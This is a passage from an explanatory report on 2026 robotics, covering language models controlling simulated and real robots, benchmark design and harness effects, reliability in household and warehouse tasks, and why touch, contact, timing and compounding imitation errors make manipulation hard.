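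The simulated tasks fall into five groups. Twelve tasks test whether a policy still works when the background, lighting and objects change, with as many as 25 irrelevant objects on the table. Six test memory. In one, an object passes by on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick a matching object. The other three groups cover precise movements, long tasks, and instructions that require understanding what things mean.

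Astra did very well on tasks that required what Understanding Robots calls "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but it struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Astra came first on average because enough of the 42 tasks required knowledge. Understanding Robots notes that a couple more tasks requiring precise movement might have put another model first.

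An example with made-up scores shows how easily this can happen. Suppose model A scores 80 on knowledge tasks and 10 on precision tasks, while model B scores 20 and 60. With 21 tasks of each kind, A leads by an average of 45 to 40. If the designers replace three knowledge tasks with precision tasks, B leads by about 43 to 40, even though the models haven't changed. A buyer couldn't tell from either average which model to use for loading a dishwasher.

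RoboDojo's leaderboard now separates agents such as Astra from vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world models. The split makes sense because an agent can stop and think, whereas a policy must act continuously. Astra did well on at least one precise task, RoboMME's simulated peg task, when it commanded the gripper itself.

### A simulated humanoid

By November, general-purpose models were controlling a whole humanoid in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a successor to the company's October tests with a physical arm. The robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The language model writes and runs code to move it, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. Every model failed at balancing in July, when there was no such controller, so the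 two sets of humanoid results aren't comparable.

Each model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success scores 100, and partial progress receives partial credit.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. September's GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, so OpenAI's line of models improved by 25 points in under three months. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It averaged about 26 points on the 39 it failed, so its score is higher than its success rate.

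The successes were concentrated in a few tasks. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks, which included watering plants and making a chess move, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes (35%).

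The models did worst at household chores. In the dishwasher task, the robot had to move one dish from a table to the rack, and the nine models together managed this in 5 of 90 episodes. In the laundry task, no episode ended with any items in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. Every model that got a box onto a shelf pressed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. That method suits a box but would work poorly for placing a plate between two prongs of a dishwasher rack.

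Artificial Analysis ran a separate dishwasher test with a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile. Seven of the nine, including GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed to control their contact with the dish and broke it at least once.

The piano and the abacus also require accuracy, so poor hand placement alone can't explain the models' trouble with dishes. A dish can slip or turn in the hand, and the robot has to hold it all the way to the rack, whereas a piano key stays in place, moves in one direction and doesn't have to be held. These results come from a simulator, however, and the friction of a simulated plate may make it easier or harder to hold than a real one.

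### The effect of the harness

Robocurve's bottle test, described earlier, shows how much a robot's score can depend on the harness. With the same model and limit on calls, new software doubled Astra's success rate and cut the median time by about three-quarters. The average computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the old software, about 26 times as much as with the new.

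Sending several movements at once, much as a VLA outputs an action chunk, saves time when nothing unexpected happens, but Astra cannot react between those movements. This works well for three stationary bottles on a table, but if one were rolling, several commands based on an old image could make matters worse.

A better harness can also supply information that a model fails to extract for itself, as the red X did in Anthropic's test. For legged robots, Berman and colleagues added a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees, which improved every configuration they tried. A view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points on their 100-point navigation scale but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6, so the best harness can differ between models.

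A low score doesn't establish that a model lacks a skill. With the same weights, Mythos Preview scored 6% at moving objects in one setup and 32% in another. The safety lesson, according to Berman and colleagues, is that tests of a model in isolation will understate what it can do once someone connects it to a good controller. A high score can also mislead if engineers built the solution to the hard part into the harness. When two models have different harnesses, their scores can't show which model is better.

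### Could these models replace specialised ones?

Some roboticists think general-purpose models could control robots directly. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might both reason well and produce good movements. The main argument is that larger models have broader knowledge and are better at planning long tasks. Widely used vision-language-action models (VLAs) have at most about 15 billion parameters, while a model like Astra has an estimated several trillion. A general-purpose model can also try to control a new robot without any recordings from it.

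In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT professor Phillip Isola argues that improvements in robot software spread slowly because developers customise most of it for each machine. If a language model in the cloud can use a robot as a tool, as it already uses a web browser, then any robot with an internet connection could become more capable through a software update. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but he argues that a mediocre ability could spread quickly to a great many machines.

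Others doubt that Astra and its successors will take over. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, says Astra is too slow to respond to sudden changes and far too large to run on the robot. A robot would still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale said of Astra's robot control, "Currently it's not very useful", although he also said it had shocked people in the field.

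Speed is the most serious of these objections, though how serious depends on the task. A laboratory that wants an arm to move a few sample tubes overnight may not mind waiting four minutes for each movement. To keep a robot balanced, the models in Anthropic's test would have had to double in speed about eight times, and even an instant answer from a data centre would take time to travel over the network. Code can do some of the fast work, as it did on the Go2, but the November results suggest that models couldn't yet write code that handles a dish well.

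Specialised models are also becoming more general. In August, Generalist and its competitor Skild both showed models that could attempt a new task after a single human demonstration, and Dream-1 can control robots it was not trained on. If this continues, a general-purpose model would have to compete with small policies that are nearly as flexible and many times faster.

It may be more realistic to expect general-purpose models to replace some of the people who train robots. Berman and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable model could produce useful training data, and Understanding Robots predicts that roboticists will use Astra to produce such data and to build simulated scenes. The model can be slow and sometimes fail, because developers can discard the failures and train a fast policy on the successes. They would have to remove the long pauses first, and someone would still have to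 reset the scene after each attempt. But a model can already do some of an operator's work, such as standing three bottles upright for $12.72, and operators' time is one of the main limits on collecting robot data.

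## How reliable robots are at everyday tasks

A success rate of 90% would be excellent in most of the tests described so far, but few employers could accept it. A warehouse arm that attempts 5,000 items a day at that rate leaves 500 for a person to handle. At 99.9%, it leaves five. Benchmarks rarely include enough trials to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so the best evidence of high reliability comes from robots that do the same job for weeks or months.

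Rivière and Denain looked for such evidence in their February 2026 survey for the research institute Epoch AI. They sorted 14 tasks into five levels of readiness, judging each by the best robot they could find, whatever its shape. They excluded robots that follow a script or have a person steering them.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
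| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots show most of the required skills with reasonable reliability | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real in a limited area | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
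| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and it pays | Picking warehouse items, underwater inspection |

Eleven of these tasks require handling objects, and of those only warehouse picking had progressed beyond the laboratory. The other three, which mainly involve moving from place to place, had all done so. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

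### From warehouse shelves to a salad

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles both hard objects, such as books, and items it has to grip gently, such as a bag of Skittles, and works at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

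The warehouse makes this much easier because its owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robot and keep them that way, and because the job is a short movement repeated thousands of times. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for human help with the rare item it can't handle. An employee has to bring Stretch to each container.

Robots are much less capable of assembling furniture. To pass Rivière and Denain's test, a robot would have to build something like an IKEA dressing table in no more than four times as long as a person takes, without having trained on that product. The closest attempt they found was a robot at Berkeley that holds wooden planks in position while a person drives all the screws. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the gripper.

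There are more demonstrations of cooking, but they also cover only parts of the task. Robots have grilled meat, made an omelette and put together a peanut butter sandwich. According to Rivière and Denain, no general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad. Even with Zippy, a system that professional chefs use, people peel and cut the ingredients first. Unlike dropping a towel, turning down the heat under pasta too late is a mistake that a robot can't fix by trying again.

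More such demonstrations have followed since February. Tianji Intelligence (2026), which built the robot arms, reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 prepared banana yogurt with two hands at a conference in November. But Rivière and Denain's test requires a robot to cook several kinds of dish and learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each, so cooking probably still belongs at the lowest level.

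### Laundry, item by item

"Laundry" covers items of very different difficulty, and the success rates that Rivière and Denain collected vary accordingly:

| Item | Company | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% success in a 24-hour run |
| Towels for commercial clients | DYNA Robotics | 99% passed the quality check |
| T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% success |
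| Harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% success |

DYNA's towel work is the strongest evidence here because it was a paid job that lasted three months and covered more than 200,000 towels. At a 99% pass rate, though, someone had to refold about 2,000 of them. In the napkin run, the robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60% of a person's, which seems generous, since it folded one napkin every 100 seconds.

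Household clothes are harder for robots to fold than the thousands of nearly identical flat towels and napkins that a commercial laundry receives, because they come in many shapes and some arrive inside out. Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. They could fold shirts only if somebody had already buttoned them. However, the company's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't trained in, so it had learned to fold more than a fixed set of garments.

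A robot's slowness matters less at home than in a factory. If the owner is out, it makes little difference whether the robot takes ten minutes or an hour to fold the laundry, as long as it finishes.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. They were ordinary chores that he thought robots couldn't yet do, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the challenges within about three months.

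Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows robots going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, opening a lock with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and scrubbing a greasy pan. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, in most cases on less than nine hours of recordings. Two gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for the hardware. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

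"Completed" here means that a robot could do the task, but not dependably. The average success rate was 52%, and the average score with partial credit was 72%. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training. It never finished a task and averaged 9% with partial credit. A few hours of recordings were therefore enough only because π0.6 had already learned from a large amount of other robot data.

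The key and the peanut butter surprised Holson most, because he had thought both tasks would require a sense of force, and the robots have no force sensors. Holson says that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can show how much the rubber fingertips and the object deform, and the policy can infer the force from that. For example, when the knife bends and the bread starts to flatten, the robot is pressing hard. This may work partly because the robot is slow. It used the key at about a fifth of human speed, which gives the camera far more time to show what is happening than it would have if a cup were slipping out of a wet gripper.

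The result with the key is also weak evidence of how the robot would do with other locks. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. Holson warns that such a policy might fail on a different table, in different light or with a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times more data. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects a long wait between a good video and a product. His comparison is Waymo, whose cars were driving on public roads in 2009, though he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

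### Homes the robot had never entered

When Physical Intelligence introduced its π0.5 robot model in April 2025, it argued that the biggest challenge in robotics was coping with new settings and objects, more than agility or dexterity. The company trained the model on data from about 104 homes, then tested it on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in other homes, with tasks such as putting clothes in a laundry basket and making a bed.

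According to Rivière and Denain, π0.5 did almost as well in these homes as a version that had trained in them. It also often failed on its first try. This suggests that the unfamiliar rooms weren't the main reason for these failures. But robots can face other unfamiliar conditions, and Physical Intelligence hadn't tested how its robots deal with dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

Figure ran a much larger test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its humanoid had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules, which were stricter than in most robot tests:

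- Tidying meant putting all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- Each towel's four corners had to meet within an inch (2.5 cm), with at most three minutes per towel.
- On the bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the fabric smooth.
- Unfinished tasks earned nothing, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

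Figure collected the training data for these tasks elsewhere and checked that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in it. The robot had therefore been trained on the tasks, but not in these homes or with these objects. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The margin of error for 420 trials is about five percentage points, or somewhat more because trials in the same home resemble each other.

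An otherwise identical model that wasn't first pretrained on Index succeeded in only 9% of trials, 47 points below Helix 2.5. Index is a collection of videos that people record of themselves doing everyday things, using a phone app or wearable cameras. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of this data. The gap is strong evidence that human video helps a robot do whole tasks, which supports NVIDIA's similar finding with GR00T 2.

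However, the weaker model began its task training with random weights. Most VLAs, including Figure's own Helix 02, start from a pretrained vision-language model. The comparison therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it's better than the usual vision-language pretraining. In the Robot Olympics, a model with vision-language pretraining but no robot pretraining failed every task, so such a model might not have done well here either.

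Figure also reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded as often as Helix 02 on the same task with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. As with π0.5, training in the test location seems to have helped little more than broader training, and neither approach made the robot dependable.

These figures cover three chores and come from the robot's maker. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they haven't had independent peer review. Figure's video shows the robot recovering from mistakes, for instance by trying a different angle after it failed to pick up an object. The robot took over five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

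In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's robot could tidy anywhere except in a controlled setting, and they called the lack of evidence for this kind of transfer the main bottleneck in robotics. With this test, there is now considerable evidence of transfer to new homes for a few chores, but a robot that fails 44% of the time isn't ready to do them unsupervised.

### Fast gains and slow robots

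By November 2026, two accounts published within weeks of each other had given very different impressions of robotics. Playground, which runs the Robot Intelligence Index, a leaderboard for robot policies, found that progress had sped up enormously. The newsletter ChinaTalk sent a team to that month's Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas, and the team's main conclusion was "The robots still suck."

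The index combines many benchmarks into one rating, similar to a chess rating. When two policies are tested on the same benchmark, one rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of getting the higher score. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, as a reference point. The top-rated policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. By 23 November, the odds were about 100 to 1.

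Most of the recent jump came from two general-purpose language models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now rank above every specialised robot model. Specialised models are still improving at roughly the older rate. In February, Rivière and Denain expected language models to help mainly with understanding and planning tasks.

Language models control robots largely by writing code, so a model's robot rating normally follows its coding ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 above. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their language models specifically to use robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. Such training would be a change from July, when Anthropic attributed its models' progress with robot dogs to general scaling.

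The ChinaTalk team acknowledges better benchmark scores, hardware and training methods, but says these are hard for non-experts to notice. The timing explains some of this. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the first day of the conference, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after the conference ended. Visitors to the exhibition hall couldn't have seen the model that now leads the index.

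A bigger reason is that the odds compare policies only with each other. If one policy finishes 10% of a set of hard tasks and another finishes 1%, the first will almost always score higher. Its rating would be much higher even though it fails nine out of ten attempts.

Playground's own absolute figures are close to that. On RoboDojo-RC's real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. These figures seem to include failed attempts, which would make a single attempt about three minutes and $11.50. Progress is more visible on easier tasks. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The leading policy had a success rate of at least 80% on 17% of their tasks in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026.

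Both accounts can be right, because robots are improving very quickly from a low level and a conference visitor sees only their current level. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the two-year pace. The higher estimate deserves much less confidence because it extends a trend of less than three months, and most of the rise in that period came from two releases.

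### Why simulator scores mislead

Simulated results should be discounted further. ChinaTalk reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo, apparently on its simulated tasks. The best language model succeeds only one time in ten on RoboDojo-RC's hardest real tasks. Those tasks are harder, so simulation explains only part of the difference, but there are good reasons to expect lower success rates on real robots even when the task is nominally the same.

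One reason is that handling objects often has a narrow margin for error. Suppose a robot has to place a peg within a millimetre of the centre of a hole. If its errors in the simulator spread around the centre with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, it succeeds about 95% of the time. If looser joints and a slightly bent finger double that spread on the real robot, it succeeds about 68% of the time. The simulator underestimated the spread by only half a millimetre, which would make no difference to a robot crossing a room, but here it lowers the success rate by 27 points.

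Contact between objects is also difficult to simulate. A simulator must calculate where two surfaces touch, how they deform and whether they slip, and it uses simplified rules to do this quickly. According to NVIDIA's *R²D²*, modern robots also have many joints and intricate mechanisms that conventional simulators don't capture well. A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's errors, for example by using a grip that holds only because the simulated friction is too high.

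Simulated tests also leave out some causes of failure. Motors overheated on Robocurve's arms and on the humanoid in the HomeBody demonstrations, but simulated motors normally don't. A simulator can also pause while a large model computes, whereas the real world keeps moving.

Simulation can still help with training. In NVIDIA's VT-Refine method, a policy first learns a two-handed assembly task from 30 real recordings, then practises by reinforcement learning in a digital copy of the workspace. The practice raised success by about 20% for a version that relied on cameras and about 40% for a version that also had touch. NVIDIA measured those gains on the physical robot, so they don't depend on the simulator being accurate.

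### Robots at paid work

The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News. The great majority follow fixed routines, so machines can be widely useful without any general skill.

Humanoids have done some narrow factory jobs. BMW says Figure 02, an earlier robot from Figure, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina. It worked about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables, but every pack has the same sockets in the same places.

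The evidence on package sorting has also improved since February, when Rivière and Denain based their rating on a one-hour video from Figure. The robot in the video was about 95% accurate and roughly four times slower than a human worker. Infobae reports that Helix 02 has since run an autonomous logistics operation for 200 hours. This longer run is better evidence of endurance, but it doesn't show that the robot could work in a different warehouse.

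Robots in less controlled buildings still rely on people. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but a remote operator had to handle many unusual situations. 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO, which it also offers for $499 a month, and plans to make the first US deliveries in 2026. The company promises only basic autonomy at first, and owners can book a remote expert for chores the robot can't do alone. The expert's time is part of the chore's cost, and a chore the expert finishes doesn't count towards NEO's success rate.

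## Why handling objects is hard

A remote expert who finishes a chore for 1X's NEO uses the robot's own arms, hands and cameras. The robot's body can therefore do some chores that its policy can't. Other failures come from the body itself, as when a motor overheats or a finger can't sense what it is holding.

### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids trained only on video of people won't become dexterous, however much video companies collect. Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, was responding to plans by Figure and Tesla.

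He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them. People far away could understand the recordings, so the recordings clearly contained the necessary information. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it presses or when it feels an object slip, so a network can't learn from video how the hand should respond to what it feels.

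Brooks supports this with studies of people. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in her muscles. Brooks also cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

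The match video is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match and had relied on touch all her life until the anaesthetic. A reader of the essay objected that an algorithm trained without touch from the start could learn to use other signals. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one.

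The robot that turned a key using only cameras is better evidence that handling objects may not require touch. *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (Nautilus, 2026) quotes Benjie Holson's conclusion that useful manipulation becomes "a data collection problem" if vision remains good enough for harder tasks. Nathan Lepora, who develops touch sensors at the University of Bristol, told Nautilus that relying entirely on vision is risky because the gains may diminish.

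In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) tested this at Toyota Research Institute. They put a touch pad on each finger of a gripper and trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without touch. On three tasks, they also varied whether the policy had a wrist camera. Every policy kept its other cameras.

| Task | Wrist camera | Success without touch | Success with touch |
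| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a rigid block | Yes | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Putting a straw through a lid | Yes | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | Yes | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | No | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| Inserting a plug | Yes | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Inserting a plug | No | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | Yes | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | No | 21.7% | 71.7% |

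Touch helped most in the bag task, which is close to Brooks's own example. It made no difference for the block, which the cameras could see well. With 60 trials for each version of the other tasks, a gap of less than about 18 points could be chance, so the gain for the plug with a wrist camera is uncertain. The study covers only one robot, one type of sensor and one training run per policy.

In *τ* (2026), a paper on adding touch to vision-language-action models (VLAs), removing the touch module cut success on four tasks from 71.25% to 28.75%. The robot still grasped the object every time using its cameras, but touch mattered for the steps that followed, such as lining up a part with a hole or pressing down a stamp.

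Brooks seems to be right that touch carries information that video lacks. But policies that relied on cameras sometimes succeeded at both the key and the plug tasks, which counts against the stronger claim that robots can't learn dexterous tasks without touch.

### Contact

A robot crossing a room can correct a small drift a few steps later, because the drift hasn't changed the room. As the head of one robotics company told Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." But objects can move when a robot touches them. Suppose a gripper that opens to 8 cm has to close around a cup 7 cm wide. It has half a centimetre of clearance on each side, so if it is a centimetre off, one finger lands on the rim and may knock the cup over, and the robot then has to deal with a cup that has moved.

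Once a finger touches something hard, a small error in position also becomes a force. If the arm and the surface together behave like a spring, the force is

F = k · x

where k is the stiffness and x is how far past the surface the arm is trying to go. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of 2 mm produces 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. At 500 newtons per metre, the same error produces one newton.

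Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to program an arm to behave like a soft spring. In an example from Quanta Magazine, an arm writing on a whiteboard should be soft towards the board and stiff along it. This method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it doesn't transfer easily to new chores. Today's VLAs mostly learn positions instead. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs for intelligent force control.

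Friction is difficult partly because its effects are abrupt. A plate on a counter stays still as the robot pushes harder, then slides when the push exceeds what friction can resist. A little water lowers that threshold without changing much in the robot's camera image.

The fingers also hide the surfaces they touch, just when the exact point of contact matters most. Even a clear view of the movement may not be enough. *VTAM* (2026), a paper on a model that combines vision and touch, points out that an eraser can cross a whiteboard without removing the stain. An outside camera may not show that the eraser is pressing too lightly.

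Soft objects are also harder to describe than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation. A crumpled towel modeled as a 20-by-20 grid of points takes 1,200 numbers, most of which can change when the robot lifts a corner. But soft objects also tolerate errors. Brooks quotes Holson's estimate that demonstration-trained robots are precise to about 1–3 cm, which is good enough for folding towels but not for inserting a key. This helps explain why laundry was further along than key insertion in Rivière and Denain's February survey.

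### Timing

A dropped object falls about 5 cm in the first 0.1 second, and a cup that falls from a 90 cm counter hits the floor after 0.43 seconds. π0 carries out half a second of movement before it processes new images, so the cup could already be on the floor by then.

The robot has slightly more time to react when a cup slips, because its fingers still partly hold the cup. If friction supports 80% of the cup's weight, it slides about 1 cm in the first 0.1 seconds and 10 cm, roughly its own height, in 0.32 seconds. A person usually tightens their grip within the first centimetre, whereas the general-purpose models in Anthropic's July tests took several seconds per answer.

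Robots can avoid some of these problems by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely at low speed. However, moving slowly doesn't help once the cup is slipping. A faster response to touch might help, but Yang and colleagues' results don't show how much. Although their sensors took about 99 readings a second, the policy used only the reading nearest to each of its decisions.

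### Long tasks

Figure's Helix 02 performed 61 actions in a row in its dishwasher demonstration. If a task has 61 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 94% of the time.

This assumes that any failure ends the task. Suppose instead that each step works 99% of the time and the robot recovers from nine failures out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then ends in permanent failure, and the whole task again succeeds 94% of the time. In this example, recovering from failures raises the success rate as much as making every step ten times more reliable.

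In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that the chance of never completing a step falls exponentially with the number of retries. A step that works half the time has a 6% chance of failing four times in a row. But this holds only if the robot notices each failure and the attempts are independent. A robot that misjudges the cup's position by two centimetres may miss in the same way every time, and if it breaks the cup, it can't retry.

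Longer tasks also require memory, and some, such as painting a room, take hours. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model, as of late summer 2026, could remember up to 15 minutes by compressing its earlier observations into text.

### How copying makes errors accumulate

The calculation for 61 steps treats each step's chance of failure as fixed. But with behaviour cloning, one mistake can lead to others by putting the robot in situations its demonstrations didn't cover.

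Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy makes a mistake in a situation taken from the expert's demonstrations, and let T be the number of steps. If J is the expected total cost of an attempt, with a cost of at most 1 per step, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The chance that the policy makes its first mistake at any given step is at most about ε. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, and on average about half the task remains. The expected number of mistakes is therefore about T × ε × T/2, which is within the bound. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, that is about 5 mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to others. Doubling the number of steps raises the expected number of mistakes to about 20. Real policies often do better, because many small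 mistakes leave the robot in a situation it can still handle.

Corrective data reduces this growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method called DAgger, in which the policy runs and an expert supplies the right action for the situations the policy reaches. Developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The expected number of extra mistakes then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover and u is 3, the example gives 0.3 expected mistakes instead of 5. If the mistake breaks the cup, u can be as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the advantage disappears.

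Robots can do even worse than the 2010 bound suggests. The bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits words or button presses, but a continuous joint command almost never matches the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that with continuous actions, a simple policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances would die out by themselves. For example, an error of 0.1 mm that grows by 10% with each command reaches about 12 mm after 50 commands. Some of π0's robots execute that many commands in one second.

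Action chunks can prevent this growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show that they do so if they are long enough and the system is stable by itself, as when a low-level controller steers the arm to each target position. During a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to its own small errors, so it can't amplify them. But longer chunks also make the robot slower to react, so developers have to compromise on the length. For less stable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances while the expert records demonstrations, so that the data includes examples of getting back on course.

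Hu and colleagues tested corrective data on real robots. They found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a collection of robot recordings. Even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best earlier policies succeeded at hanging a T-shirt only about 75% of the time. In their method, RaC, an operator takes over when failure looks imminent, moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the step. Moving back is usually easier than completing the step, because a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways but can go onto the hanger in only a few. RaC did better than earlier methods at hanging shirts, sealing a lid and packing a takeaway box, with a tenth of the data collection time.

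### Hands, heat, wear and power

Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. It is durable, but unlike human fingers, it can do little to turn an object within its grip.

Motors also overheat. A motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the load roughly quadruples the heat. Holding a heavy box in place can heat the motors even though nothing moves. According to Understanding AI, operators of Unitree's G1 humanoid get 5 to 15 minutes of work out of the robot, followed by 10 minutes of rest, so it works about 33% to 60% of the time. The G1 is a cheap robot, and more expensive ones may do better.

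Wear can take a long time to cause a fault. Agility Robotics found that some of its humanoids fell over when they crouched, but only after thousands of steps. A circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching disconnected a cable. Maintaining touch sensors can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that the baseline readings of their cheap pads varied after replacement, which could mislead a policy trained with the old pads.

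A fixed arm can draw power from the wall, but a mobile robot has to carry a battery, and a legged robot may fall if the battery dies. Making the robot bigger doesn't easily solve this. Brooks points out that doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy, while the cross-section of its limbs, which determines their strength, grows only fourfold.

### Better models or better machines

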